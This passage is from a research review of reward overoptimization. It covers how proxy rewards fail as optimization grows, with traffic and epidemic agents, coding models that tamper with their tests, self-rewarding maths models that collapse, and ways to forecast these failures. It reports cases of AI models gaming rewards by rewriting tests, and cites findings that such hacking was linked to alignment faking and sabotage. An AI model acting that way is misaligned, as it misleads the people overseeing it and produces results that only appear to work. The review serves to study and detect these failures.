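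The critics are therefore right to question the independence assumption behind the reassuring result, that light-tailed errors let true reward keep growing. The warning about KL penalties does not depend on that assumption. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve high proxy reward with little KL divergence from the starting policy, and if the true reward is light-tailed, its average under those policies stays near its starting value.

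*Take Goodhart Seriously* goes further and argues that the strong outcome is plausibly the default, because a proxy's errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. But those conditions are sufficient for a good outcome and may not be necessary, so their narrowness is weak evidence of how often the outcome is bad. In Gui and colleagues' tests, 59 combinations had no bad upper tail, which is some evidence against such a default, although the tests stopped at n = 32, or 2.5 nats.

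### The same limit can have very different paths

When error is independent of true reward, the tail of the error distribution determines where true reward ends up, but not how much optimization it takes to get there. Suppose the power-law errors in the table were all 100 times smaller. The figures for proxy scores of 2 and above would stay the same, because shrinking every error doesn't change how much rarer an error of t is than one of t − 1. But only one answer in 16,000 would score at least 2, instead of five in eight. Almost all of the top half of answers would be good, and the share of good answers would still be about 99% at 5 nats. It wouldn't fall to 80% until 9.7 nats, and with more optimization it would approach the same limit of 50%.

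Gui and colleagues found a similar delay in simulations with Student's t distributions, a heavy-tailed family. True reward had clearly turned down by n = 512 with the heaviest tails but was still rising with the lightest, although the theory implies that it must eventually return to its starting average.

True reward can also change direction more than once as optimization increases. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations with log-normal error, which has a heavy tail, true reward rose, fell and then rose to a new high, though they warned that the calculations might not be reliable. Gui and colleagues later proved that a bounded true reward eventually returns to its starting average under log-normal error, so the second rise can't last even if it is real.

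Testing can't show what happens in the limit either, because it can't reach the far end of the tail. Two proxies can rank answers equally well except in the top millionth of their scores, which contains the best possible answers under one proxy and the worst under the other. At n = 1,000, or 5.9 nats, the average true rewards of the answers they select differ by at most 0.1% of the possible range. At n = 10 million, or 15 nats, nearly every selected answer comes from that top millionth, so the two proxies give opposite results.

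## When has true reward dropped suddenly?

The best-known sudden drops in true reward come from small agents in simulations. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards. In five cases, true reward fell as the agents' neural networks got larger, and in four of those it fell abruptly. Since 2025, researchers have also seen true reward drop within a short stretch of training in language models, usually after a model learned to collect reward without doing the task.

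### Larger networks in simulated traffic, epidemics and games

Pan and colleagues trained agents in simulators of road traffic, a COVID epidemic, and insulin treatment for diabetes, and in the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy reward, they trained networks of different sizes and then scored them on the true reward. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

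| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes, abruptly |
| COVID | Penalty for illness too small | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes, abruptly |
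| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty added for shooting | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes, but not abruptly |

In the best-known example, an agent controls a car on a highway entrance ramp. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stop the car on the ramp and leave it there. The highway cars no longer have to slow down, and because they greatly outnumber the one on the ramp, the average speed goes up.

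Suppose, for example, that 20 cars are travelling along 600 metres of highway at 30 metres per second. If a car on the ramp merges and everyone slows to 28 metres per second, the trip takes 21.4 seconds. If it stops instead, the average speed of the 21 cars is 28.6 metres per second, so stopping scores higher on the proxy. Twenty drivers save 1.4 seconds each, but if the stuck driver's trip counts as five minutes, the average trip takes 33 seconds. Crawling onto the highway would score worse on the proxy than either choice, because it would slow everyone behind the car. The agent therefore can't get from merging to stopping through gradual improvements in the proxy.

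In the epidemic simulator, agents with larger neural networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it meant restricting people when few were visibly ill. This counts as a drop because the true reward includes political cost, though some people would call it good policy.

The diabetes agents with larger networks gave patients more insulin, which reduced dangerous episodes but raised the expected cost of treatment. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so extra insulin saves money only if it prevents at least one visit per 4,200 units, approximately. Doses can rise a little at a time, which may explain why true reward didn't fall abruptly here.

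The Riverraid proxy that penalized shooting was harmless overall. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, although some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. The other Riverraid proxy did no harm as networks grew, but when the researchers trained an agent for longer on a proxy of this kind, true reward rose and then fell. A proxy that looks safe under one kind of optimization pressure, such as larger networks, can therefore still fail under another, such as longer training.

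### What could have given a warning?

Pan and colleagues measured how well each proxy correlated with the true reward over 30 simulated episodes, using one version of each agent from early in training and another from when its proxy score was highest. The correlation was usually strongly positive, and it was lower but still high in the trained agents. It was negative only in the highway case with average speed, the most famous example, so a simple correlation check might have caught that problem. In the other cases, the true reward dropped despite the high correlation.

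The proxy reward rose rapidly at the same network size where true reward dropped. A developer could notice that jump, but only after training the harmful agent. The researchers also built detectors that compared each agent's actions with those of a trusted agent, and tested them on five tasks with 10 to 23 trained agents each. Every detector did little better than guessing on at least one task, giving a harmful agent a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time. On the epidemic task, one detector did so 88% of the time. The agents' behaviour contained usable signals, but nobody could have known in advance which detector to trust.

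The small number of agents also limits what we can conclude from the curves. Averaging each agent's score over 5 to 32 episodes reduces evaluation noise but doesn't account for variation between training runs, so a few unlucky runs could look like a threshold in network size. The change in strategy is stronger evidence than the shape of the curves, because a car that never merges is behaving in a recognizably different way.

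### A switch between strategies

These drops are compatible with the smooth curves that Gao and colleagues measured, because the horizontal axes differ. Gao and colleagues followed policies as they moved away from a starting point. Pan and colleagues plotted true reward against network size, with a separately trained agent at each point. Two agents of nearly the same size can learn very different strategies, so their true rewards can differ widely.

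Training favours the strategy that earns the most proxy reward among those it can find. As networks grow, each strategy's proxy score may change smoothly, but at some size a different strategy can start to score highest. True reward then changes suddenly by the full difference between the two strategies. If this were all that happened, proxy reward would not jump, because the two strategies would have equal proxy scores at the point where one overtook the other. Pan and colleagues saw proxy reward rise rapidly, which suggests that the smaller networks had failed to find, or could not carry out, a strategy that would already have scored better.

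The 2022 language model experiments also contained switches, such as the one on the riddle about something full of holes, but they don't show up in an average over many questions. The highway agent faces one kind of situation, so one switch changes nearly all of its score.

Pan and colleagues therefore showed a sudden drop that extrapolating from smaller networks would have missed. Their network-size experiments did not show that a given agent's true reward drops suddenly during training. They point to the danger of testing a reward function on one generation of models and reusing it on a larger one.

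### Larger language models

The 2022 finding that policy size barely mattered in language models came from only two sizes. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested four sizes of story-writing policy, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The proxy was a 4-billion-parameter language model that chose the better of two stories, and the gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes.

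When the proxy judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing, larger policies peaked sooner. The two smallest peaked near the end of training, which lasted about 460 steps, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. The largest policy also had the highest peak. With a judge trained to give its verdict immediately, the 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving until about step 450.

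This weakens the 2022 finding but doesn't overturn it. Raychev and colleagues measured optimization in training steps, while Gao and colleagues measured it in KL, and a larger policy may cover more KL per step. Each setting also had only one run. The results show an earlier turning point and no clear jump. The decline could still be large. In one run with a reasoning judge, the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. On the usual Elo scale, stories from the peak version would win about 85% of comparisons with stories from the final version.

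A gold judge's scores can also fail to reveal a change in the policy's strategy. In one setting where the judge gave immediate verdicts, 94% of the stories the policy wrote when its gold score peaked began with the same line.

### Coding models that return to an exploit

Coding tasks are closer to the highway example, because a single exploit can earn full reward on almost every problem. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two language models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. They deliberately left the tests open to tampering but never suggested it to the models.

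For about the first 10 steps, both models often tampered with the tests, but their own programs failed the replacement tests they wrote. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. They then went back to tampering, but now wrote tests that any program would pass, and this exploit came to dominate training. All ten runs, five for each model, went through the same three phases.

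After 200 steps, the 4-billion-parameter model tampered with the tests on 99.9% of new problems, and the other model did so on 78.9%. With the tests locked, they solved 1.2% and 1.9% of the problems, while versions trained without access to the tests solved 15.2% and 6.8%. Honest solutions had been rare even in the middle phase, so the models had little true reward to lose, and the harm was mostly that they didn't improve.

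The models switched rapidly to tampering, even though it had become less common by step 20. A developer who extended that decline would have expected tampering to disappear, but the failed attempts in the first few steps were a clear warning to anyone who read the models' programs.

Wu and Tang also tested what caused the return to tampering, so their evidence for a switch between strategies is stronger than that from the traffic experiments. A model that solves one problem in ten, and whose programs all compile, earns 0.8 points on average, while a working exploit earns 3.5. If the model solved nine in ten, it would earn 3.2, and the exploit would add little. The training algorithm compares each answer with others to the same problem, so an exploit gets much less reinforcement when the honest answers also succeed.

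When the researchers made the problems easier, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them honestly and never returned to tampering. The other model, which solved fewer problems, did return to it. The researchers then capped how many correct answers could count towards each update, at between 10 and 50 out of 256. With lower caps, both models stopped solving problems honestly sooner. The timing of the switch therefore depends on how much reward the model earns from honest solutions, as well as on how much optimization it has undergone.

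Wu and Tang found a pattern in the models' internal activity associated with taking shortcuts. When an exploit and another answer were picked at random, the exploit scored higher on this pattern about 97% of the time. The signal rose along with tampering, so it detected tampering well but didn't give early warning. Penalizing answers with a strong signal during training reduced tampering to 24.9% and 15.1%, and honest solve rates recovered to 12.0% and 5.1%.

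### A slower collapse, and effects outside the task

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained seven open models of up to 32 billion parameters on programming problems with incomplete tests. In their main results, the score on a complete set of tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the score on the incomplete tests reached 0.86. Exploits spread to nearly 65% of answers over the final 60 steps. The score on the complete tests had a clear turning point, but its drop took dozens of updates.

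Beigi and colleagues found an earlier signal. They showed saved versions of the models a fixed set of programs and asked whether each program solved its problem, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The models' answers improved before exploits became common, and they helped forecast later exploits even when the rate of exploits was still low.

Learning an exploit can cause harm beyond the task where the model learned it, and a score on that task would not measure this harm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), exploits learned in coding environments were associated with pretending to be aligned, cooperating with malicious goals and sabotage-like actions when the model worked as an agent. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) cites the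 Anthropic study among those where reinforcement learning found rare exploits and rapidly made them common. Beigi and colleagues also found that versions of their models that understood the flawed tests better did worse on tests of misalignment outside coding.

### Models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

Some of the steepest drops happen when a model supplies its own reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each maths problem 32 times and rewarded answers that matched the most common one. Matching is a reasonable proxy for correctness at first, because the most common answer is often right. But the model can get a perfect score by giving the same answer to every problem.

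When a model was trained on 17,398 hard problems, its accuracy on separate test problems roughly doubled, peaking after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. The proxy reward and the KL divergence jumped at the same time as the collapse, and the model ended up writing nearly random text followed by a standard final answer. Both jumps could be detected without knowing the correct answers, but they gave no early warning.

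*Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports that three self-rewarding methods collapsed on both training sets. In one example, the model reasoned correctly but gave 0 as its final answer to match its other attempts. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that when a model judged its own solutions, its accuracy fell sharply late in training while its reward kept rising. Adding the correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

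A small set of correct answers also helps developers stop training before accuracy collapses. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so holding back 1% of the training problems, about 174, was enough to locate the peak. Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, much as easier problems helped one of Wu and Tang's models. Using the original model's most common answers as fixed labels made training much more stable, because the model could no longer change the labels by changing its answers.

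### A threshold in the number of problems

When Shafayat and colleagues trained on a test set of only 30 problems, accuracy did not collapse. He and colleagues later found that self-rewarded training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently failed with 512 or more. Ding (2026) explains this threshold with a simple model in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*.

Suppose each of N problems has two possible answers, A and B, and the model gives A with probability p. If it samples three answers and rewards those in the majority, the average push towards A is proportional to:

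F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push is positive when A is more likely and negative when B is, so whichever is already more likely on each problem becomes even more likely. If A is more likely on half the problems and B on the other half, the pushes cancel across the whole set.

The problems also share parameters, so the model can develop a general bias towards A. While the model is still undecided on the problems, with p between 21% and 79%, a small bias strengthens the push on problems that favour A and weakens it on those that favour B, so the pushes no longer cancel and the bias grows. Once p leaves that range, the bias shrinks.

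The outcome is a race. Each problem gets only 1/N of the training signal, so it takes N times as long to become certain. The shared bias receives the signal from every problem, so its growth rate doesn't depend on N. More problems therefore give the bias more time to grow. If λ measures how strongly the shared parameters affect each problem, and F₀ is the size of the push at the start, the bias is eventually multiplied by:

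(0.096 / F₀) raised to the power λ²N

Here 0.096 is the size of the push when a problem leaves the undecided range. If the model starts by giving its most common answer 62% of the time, F₀ is 0.058 and the ratio is 1.67. With λ² = 0.01, the bias grows 1.67-fold with 100 problems, 13-fold with 500 and 170-fold with 1,000. If the bias must grow 100-fold to overturn the minority's answers, the threshold is about 900 problems, above which every problem ends up with the same answer.

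Ding's simulations showed a sharp transition in N, as the formula predicts. In a small language-model-style network, removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely and restoring it brought collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The formula was much less useful for forecasting in that network. Predictions made before training ranked the runs by risk, but they underestimated collapse and were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

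The threshold here is in the number of problems and, as with the traffic agents, not in the amount of training. A developer who tested the method on 100 problems could see no drop in true reward at any number of training steps, then see true reward collapse with 1,000 problems.

### Can developers forecast the onset?

A change can look sudden because its early stages affect very few answers. Suppose a model uses an exploit in one answer out of 1,000 and the share doubles every five steps. The share reaches 6.4% after 30 steps and about half after 45. Developers who watch the average score would see little until late in the process, but they would have much more notice if they knew about the exploit and counted how often the model used it.

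Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked known exploits from the start of training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against a language model judge and added a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They tested four features on each of two datasets, with one run per combination. The model learned to exploit the rewarded feature in six of the eight runs.

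In the six affected runs, exploiting took hold between step 68 and step 478. Wang and colleagues describe its emergence as gradual, but in five of the six runs the share of answers using the feature then rose by at least 40% in the next 100 steps. In the sixth, the feature was a rigid output format that was hard for the model to produce. The score without the bonus levelled off or fell, so these runs are stronger evidence of rapid changes in behaviour than of sudden drops in true reward.

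Exploiting began sooner when the feature was more common in good answers, relative to bad ones, during the first 60 steps. It began by step 116 when good answers were about as likely as bad ones to contain the feature, or slightly more likely, but after step 450 when they had only about half the odds of containing it. Features that come with good answers spread at first because training rewards those answers. This pattern is promising but not established, since there were only six cases.

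Deng and colleagues tested forecasting on a much larger scale, with 325 training runs on coding problems. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half the answers were exploits. A model that exploited more often before training did not necessarily reach that point sooner. Onset also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem, and varied between runs with identical settings.

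Their simulator, SimHack, tracks the chances of a correct answer, an exploit or some other failure on each problem. It learns from real runs how those chances change across all the problems when one kind of answer is rewarded. The researchers fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training plans. Its predictions of the median onset were typically off by 11.3%.

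Using the median of five runs of each new plan to predict five further runs gave an error of 23.5%. Chance affects the timing so much that a single training run is a poor guide to when the next one will collapse. The researchers also used the simulator to help choose four problem orderings that, in real training, delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard ones.

These forecasts are strong evidence that a rapid switch can be predicted. They require a detector for the exploit, and the exploit must already have appeared in smaller runs on the same problems. A developer whose small traffic agents had always merged could not have made such a forecast, because those agents had never shown the exploit.

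## Does a sudden drop depend on how pressure and harm are measured?

Whether a fall in true reward looks sudden depends on how we measure the reward and the optimization pressure. The same switch from honest behaviour to an exploit can look abrupt on one scale and gradual on another.

### One exploit on five scales

Suppose a chatbot can give only two kinds of answer. An honest answer has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0, and an exploit has the reverse. Before optimization, one answer in a million is an exploit. Optimization produces the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β by multiplying the probability of each kind of answer by e^(λ × proxy reward), where the pressure λ is 1/β, then rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one.

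The odds of an exploit start at about e^(−13.8), and optimization multiplies them by e^λ. The exploit's share of answers is therefore:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(13.8 − λ))

The share is 10% at λ = 11.6, 50% at 13.8 and 90% at 16.0. If a developer lowered β from 0.086 to 0.062, average true reward would fall from 0.9 to 0.1, with little warning at stronger penalties.

The same fall is gradual when plotted against KL. As the divergence rises from 1.1 to 12.1 nats, true reward stays within 0.03 of a straight line between those two points. Moving another percentage point of answers to the exploit adds λ/100 nats, which rises only from 0.12 to 0.16 over this range.

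| Scale | 10% exploits | 90% exploits | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure, λ | 11.6 | 16.0 | 1.4-fold |
| KL (nats) | 1.1 | 12.1 | 11-fold |
| n in best-of-n | 105,000 | 2.3 million | 22-fold |
| Average proxy reward | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9-fold |
| Training (steps × learning rate) | 500,007 | 500,020 | 0.003% |

The figures for n are calculated from the chance that at least one of n answers is an exploit. The training figures use a rule from *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a blog post by the research group Geodesic. In its simple model of reinforcement learning, each update favours a strategy in proportion to how often the policy uses it, multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. A rare exploit therefore grows extremely slowly at first. Reaching a share of one in 1,000 takes 99.9% of the time needed to reach 10%.

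Real training can reinforce only the answers it samples, as *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out. With eight answers per step, a one-in-a-million exploit would first appear after about 125,000 steps on average, so luck would largely determine when it becomes common. Geodesic also found that simulated runs that started identically could end up with different strategies.

Increasing model size can also cause a switch, as in the highway example. Suppose the pressure stays at 13.8, but larger models carry out the exploit better, raising the exploit's proxy advantage from 0.8 points to 1.2. Its share then jumps from 6% to 94%.

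If two scales for optimization pressure put a sequence of policies in the same order, true reward peaks at the same policy on both, so switching scales can't create or remove a turning point. But the scale does affect how steep the fall is and how easily someone could extrapolate it.

### Comparing optimization methods fairly

In the two-strategy example, most of the KL divergence can come from changes that have almost no effect on true reward. All the honest answers have the same proxy score, so best-of-n changes only the exploit's share of answers, and the divergence is 1.1 nats when that share reaches 10%. If answers of each kind differed very slightly in proxy score, best-of-n would also favour the highest-scoring ones within each kind. The divergence would then be 10.6 nats, the value given by the standard formula, but the true reward would be practically the same.

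Reinforcement learning can also increase KL through changes that don't affect reward. For example, if 20 independent features of the chatbot's style each follow a bell curve, shifting them all by one standard deviation adds 10 nats. This may partly explain why Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n.

Proxy score is a fairer basis for comparing the two methods because both optimize it. In the two-strategy example, an average proxy reward of 0.5 means that half the answers are exploits, whichever method produced them. This would explain why the 2022 gold reward curves for the two methods looked more alike when plotted against proxy score than against KL.

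Proxy scores from different reward models aren't directly comparable, because each model can have its own units and starting point. But within one reward model, they can reveal a large change that other measures of optimization miss. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system whose developers optimized a language model's written instructions. One revision adopted the vocabulary that an automated judge preferred. Counting edits would have made this look like a small amount of optimization, but the judge's pass rate for the model's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model's precision at identifying defects didn't change.

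### One failure in many uses

Average true reward is a sensible measure when harms add up and good answers can compensate for bad ones. For a severe or irreversible harm, the chance that it happens at least once may matter more. If each use independently has probability p of an exploit, that chance over m uses is:

1 − (1 − p)^m

With 1,000 uses, the chance reaches 50% when p is only 0.07%, at λ = 6.5 instead of 13.8. It rises from 10% to 90% between λ = 4.7 and λ = 7.7. On the KL scale, this rise happens between 0.0004 and 0.016 nats, while average true reward falls only from 0.9999 to 0.998. The risk therefore looks almost like a jump at zero when plotted against KL, although the fall in average reward looked gradual on the same scale.

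With a million uses, the chance of at least one failure is already 63% before any optimization. Wide deployment can therefore make a system unsafe by making a rare failure likely, even if the system's average performance doesn't drop.

The calculation changes if someone repeats the same prompt. Suppose the average failure rate across prompts is 0.1%. If every prompt fails 0.1% of the time, 1,000 attempts at any one prompt give a 63% chance of at least one failure. If one prompt in 1,000 always fails and the others never do, repeating a randomly chosen prompt gives only a 0.1% chance, regardless of the number of attempts.

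Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied this difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using repeated attempts at maths problems and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its rules. For any one prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with more attempts. Averaged over many prompts, it often shrinks much more slowly because attempts at a few prompts almost never succeed. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of no success in k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or 9% after ten attempts, compared with 0.1% for a single prompt with a 50% success rate.

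### Jumps inside an average

In the 2022 experiments, averaging over prompts hid the switches on the riddle. A variant of the two-strategy example shows how much averaging can reduce the steepness of a drop. Suppose each of many prompts has its own exploit, and the pressures at which these exploits reach 50% are spread evenly between λ = 5 and λ = 25. The drop on any one prompt is 25 percentage points per unit of λ at its steepest, but the average over all prompts drops by only about 5 points per unit through most of the range. If every exploit took over at the same pressure, the average would drop as steeply as it does on each prompt.

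Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found this pattern in the initial training of language models. They tracked how well models of up to 6 billion parameters predicted individual tokens across more than 110 training runs. The error on a token typically stayed level, fell over a short interval, then levelled off again. The drop came at different times for different tokens, and adding up these steps closely reproduced the smooth curve for the average error. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, also found groups of examples whose abrupt improvements were not visible in the average.

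Neither experiment measured overoptimization, so the smooth 2022 reward curves may not contain similar steps. Still, both experiments show that a smooth average is weak evidence about individual prompts. If the harm is concentrated in medical questions, for instance, a developer needs a separate curve for those questions to see it.

### Are sudden new abilities an illusion?

A similar dispute concerns abilities that language models seem to gain suddenly as they get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

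Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the apparent suddenness of these abilities came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently. As its accuracy per token rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1% to 2.8%, 35% and 90%. A test that gives no credit for partly correct answers would show almost no improvement at first, then a rapid rise.

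They tested this on arithmetic with four models from the GPT-3 family. Performance improved smoothly with size when they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer. With more test questions, they also found that the smaller models did better than chance even under the strict scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

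But a smoother metric can also measure the wrong thing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes this objection to the Brier score, which penalizes the squared errors in a model's probabilities. Suppose a test has four options per question, each correct a quarter of the time. A model that is always certain of the first option gets an average penalty of 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75. The penalty is halved, even though neither model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

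Some jumps also remain under continuous metrics. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols among the tasks that still show discontinuities. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed models of 14 million to 410 million parameters through training, with ten random starting points for each size. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved version and the next.

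A jump in probability doesn't by itself show that the underlying change was sudden. In the two-strategy example, the exploit's probability follows a steep S-curve even though the logarithm of its odds rises in a straight line. Baherwani and colleagues have stronger evidence because they also found a change inside the models. They recovered most of the improvement by copying some of the later version's attention patterns into the version before the jump. These patterns control what earlier text the model uses.

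The jumps came at different times in different runs, though earlier on average in larger models. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that on some tasks, runs from different random starting points either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed, while the share of successful runs changed continuously with model size. An average over many runs could therefore rise smoothly even if a plot of one run per model size showed a jump. This is another reason to be cautious about the apparent thresholds in the traffic and epidemic experiments.

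*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. This seems right. Even when the metric explains a jump, the harm can be sudden. If a cyberattack works only when all ten steps are correct, increasing accuracy per step from 70% to 99% raises its success rate from 2.8% to 90%. Tracking per-step accuracy helps developers predict that change, but the harm to victims depends on whether the whole attack succeeds.

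### Forecasting rare failures

Running n ordinary tests gives little information about failures much rarer than one in n. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that finding no failures in testing can't distinguish a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Developers need a measurement that changes before the first failure appears.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, score each prompt by its probability of producing the bad behaviour, even if the model's sampled answer is harmless. They extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities. In their model of the tail, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the negative logarithm of the highest probability by a roughly constant factor.

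For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a failure probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 13.8 and 9.2, so the second is two thirds of the first. If each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts also multiplies the logarithm by two thirds, it falls to 6.1 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 4.1 for the riskiest in 100,000, which correspond to failure probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%.

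The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The forecasts are useful, but a developer relying on them would still need a wide safety margin.

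Jones and colleagues forecast the effect of using a fixed model more, assuming that future prompts resemble those in the test. Their forecasts don't directly cover further optimization, which changes the model. They also tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, far short of billions of uses.

In the two-strategy example, a developer could also forecast along the pressure axis. In 100,000 answers, exploits would appear about 15 times at λ = 5 and 110 times at λ = 7. The logarithm of the odds rises by one per unit of λ, so the developer could extend the line and predict that exploits will make up half of answers near λ = 13.8. At λ = 7, when the developer could make this forecast, average true reward would have fallen by only 0.1%. Like the SimHack forecasts, this one needs a detector for the exploit, and the line stays straight only if the exploit's proxy advantage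 stays the same.

Finding the first examples is still difficult. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of training a model to generate realistic examples of a rare behaviour. None of the earlier training methods beat the simple baseline of sampling until enough real examples appear and then training on them. That baseline is hardest to use when the behaviour is extremely rare.

### Choosing a scale for each decision

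Developers need a pressure scale that matches what they are about to change, and a harm measure that matches what they want to avoid.

| Decision | Pressure scale | Harm measure |
|---|---|---|
| When to stop a training run | Training steps | True reward on each type of task, plus known exploits |
| How strong a KL penalty to use | λ, or 1/β | True reward near the planned setting |
| Whether to use best-of-n or reinforcement learning | Score from the same reward model | True reward at equal proxy scores |
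| Whether to reuse a reward model with a larger policy | Model size, with several runs at each size | Share of runs that learn an exploit |
| Whether to release a system widely | Expected number of uses | Chance of at least one severe failure |

KL is still useful for setting a budget within a single method. In the two-strategy example, raising the budget from 6 to 7 nats increases the exploit's share by only about 7 percentage points, but raising it from 0 to 1 nat can take a system with 1,000 uses from no added risk to near-certain failure. A KL budget that protects average quality can therefore be far too loose to prevent a single catastrophic failure.

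## How is a falling score related to catastrophe?

A gold score measures how highly a judge rates a policy's answers, and a large fall in it need not mean much harm. The scores in the 2022 experiments were in standard deviations of the judge's ratings, and a judge might rate a rambling answer as low as one that recommends a fatal dose of a medicine. The judge was itself a language model, so an answer that it mistakenly rated highly could do damage without lowering the score. The outputs were chat answers, which have no effect until someone acts on them, while a system that runs a power grid can do damage directly.

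The gold score's zero is also in the wrong place for measuring harm, because it marks the policy's quality before optimization. Suppose a chatbot at first saves its users ten minutes per question, and each point of gold reward is worth four minutes. At a gold score of −2, it still saves them two minutes, and it only starts to waste their time below −2.5. If it had instead wasted five minutes per question at first, it would still waste one minute at a gold score of 1. Likewise, a chatbot can still be worth using after "catastrophic Goodhart", which means a return to the starting policy's true reward.

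### Measuring harm against a world without the agent

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, November 2026) sets a more useful zero point, the baseline value, which is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. An agent that does worse than this is harmful. A robot that knocks over a vase is harmful in this sense, but nobody would call that a catastrophe, so the definition needs a second reference point for scale.

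Marklund and colleagues measure catastrophe against the orthogonal value, which is the value of a history of the world that has nothing to do with human preferences. Formally, the shortest program generates this history without any information about what people want. Many papers use the worst possible outcome instead, but Marklund and colleagues think that is the wrong comparison because it describes an agent that knows what people want and works against it. The usual worry about AI is closer to people cutting down a rainforest, who harm the animals without trying to.

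The main illustration is the video game Minecraft, where players build things out of blocks. A player has spent a long time building a city and is about to bring in an AI agent to help. Without the agent, the city would keep improving, which gives the baseline value. A very short program could fill the world with random blocks, or with nothing but air. Either would wipe out the city, so the orthogonal value is far below the baseline. For a player with a phobia of spiders, the worst case might be a city of giant spider-shaped buildings. Random blocks would almost never form such a city, so the orthogonal value is still far above the worst case.

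An agent's performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if:

V ≤ baseline − η × (baseline − orthogonal)

η is the share of the existing and expected benefits that the agent destroys. Marklund and colleagues calculate the baseline and orthogonal values for a small artificial world, a 48-by-48 grid with one good square and one bad square in random places. Past human activity has left the world near the good square, and without an agent it tends to drift closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the present position and 3.7 from expected improvement. The orthogonal value is zero because a path unrelated to human preferences is as likely to pass the bad square as the good one. An agent that achieves 7.0 is therefore catastrophic to degree 0.1, and one that achieves 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5.

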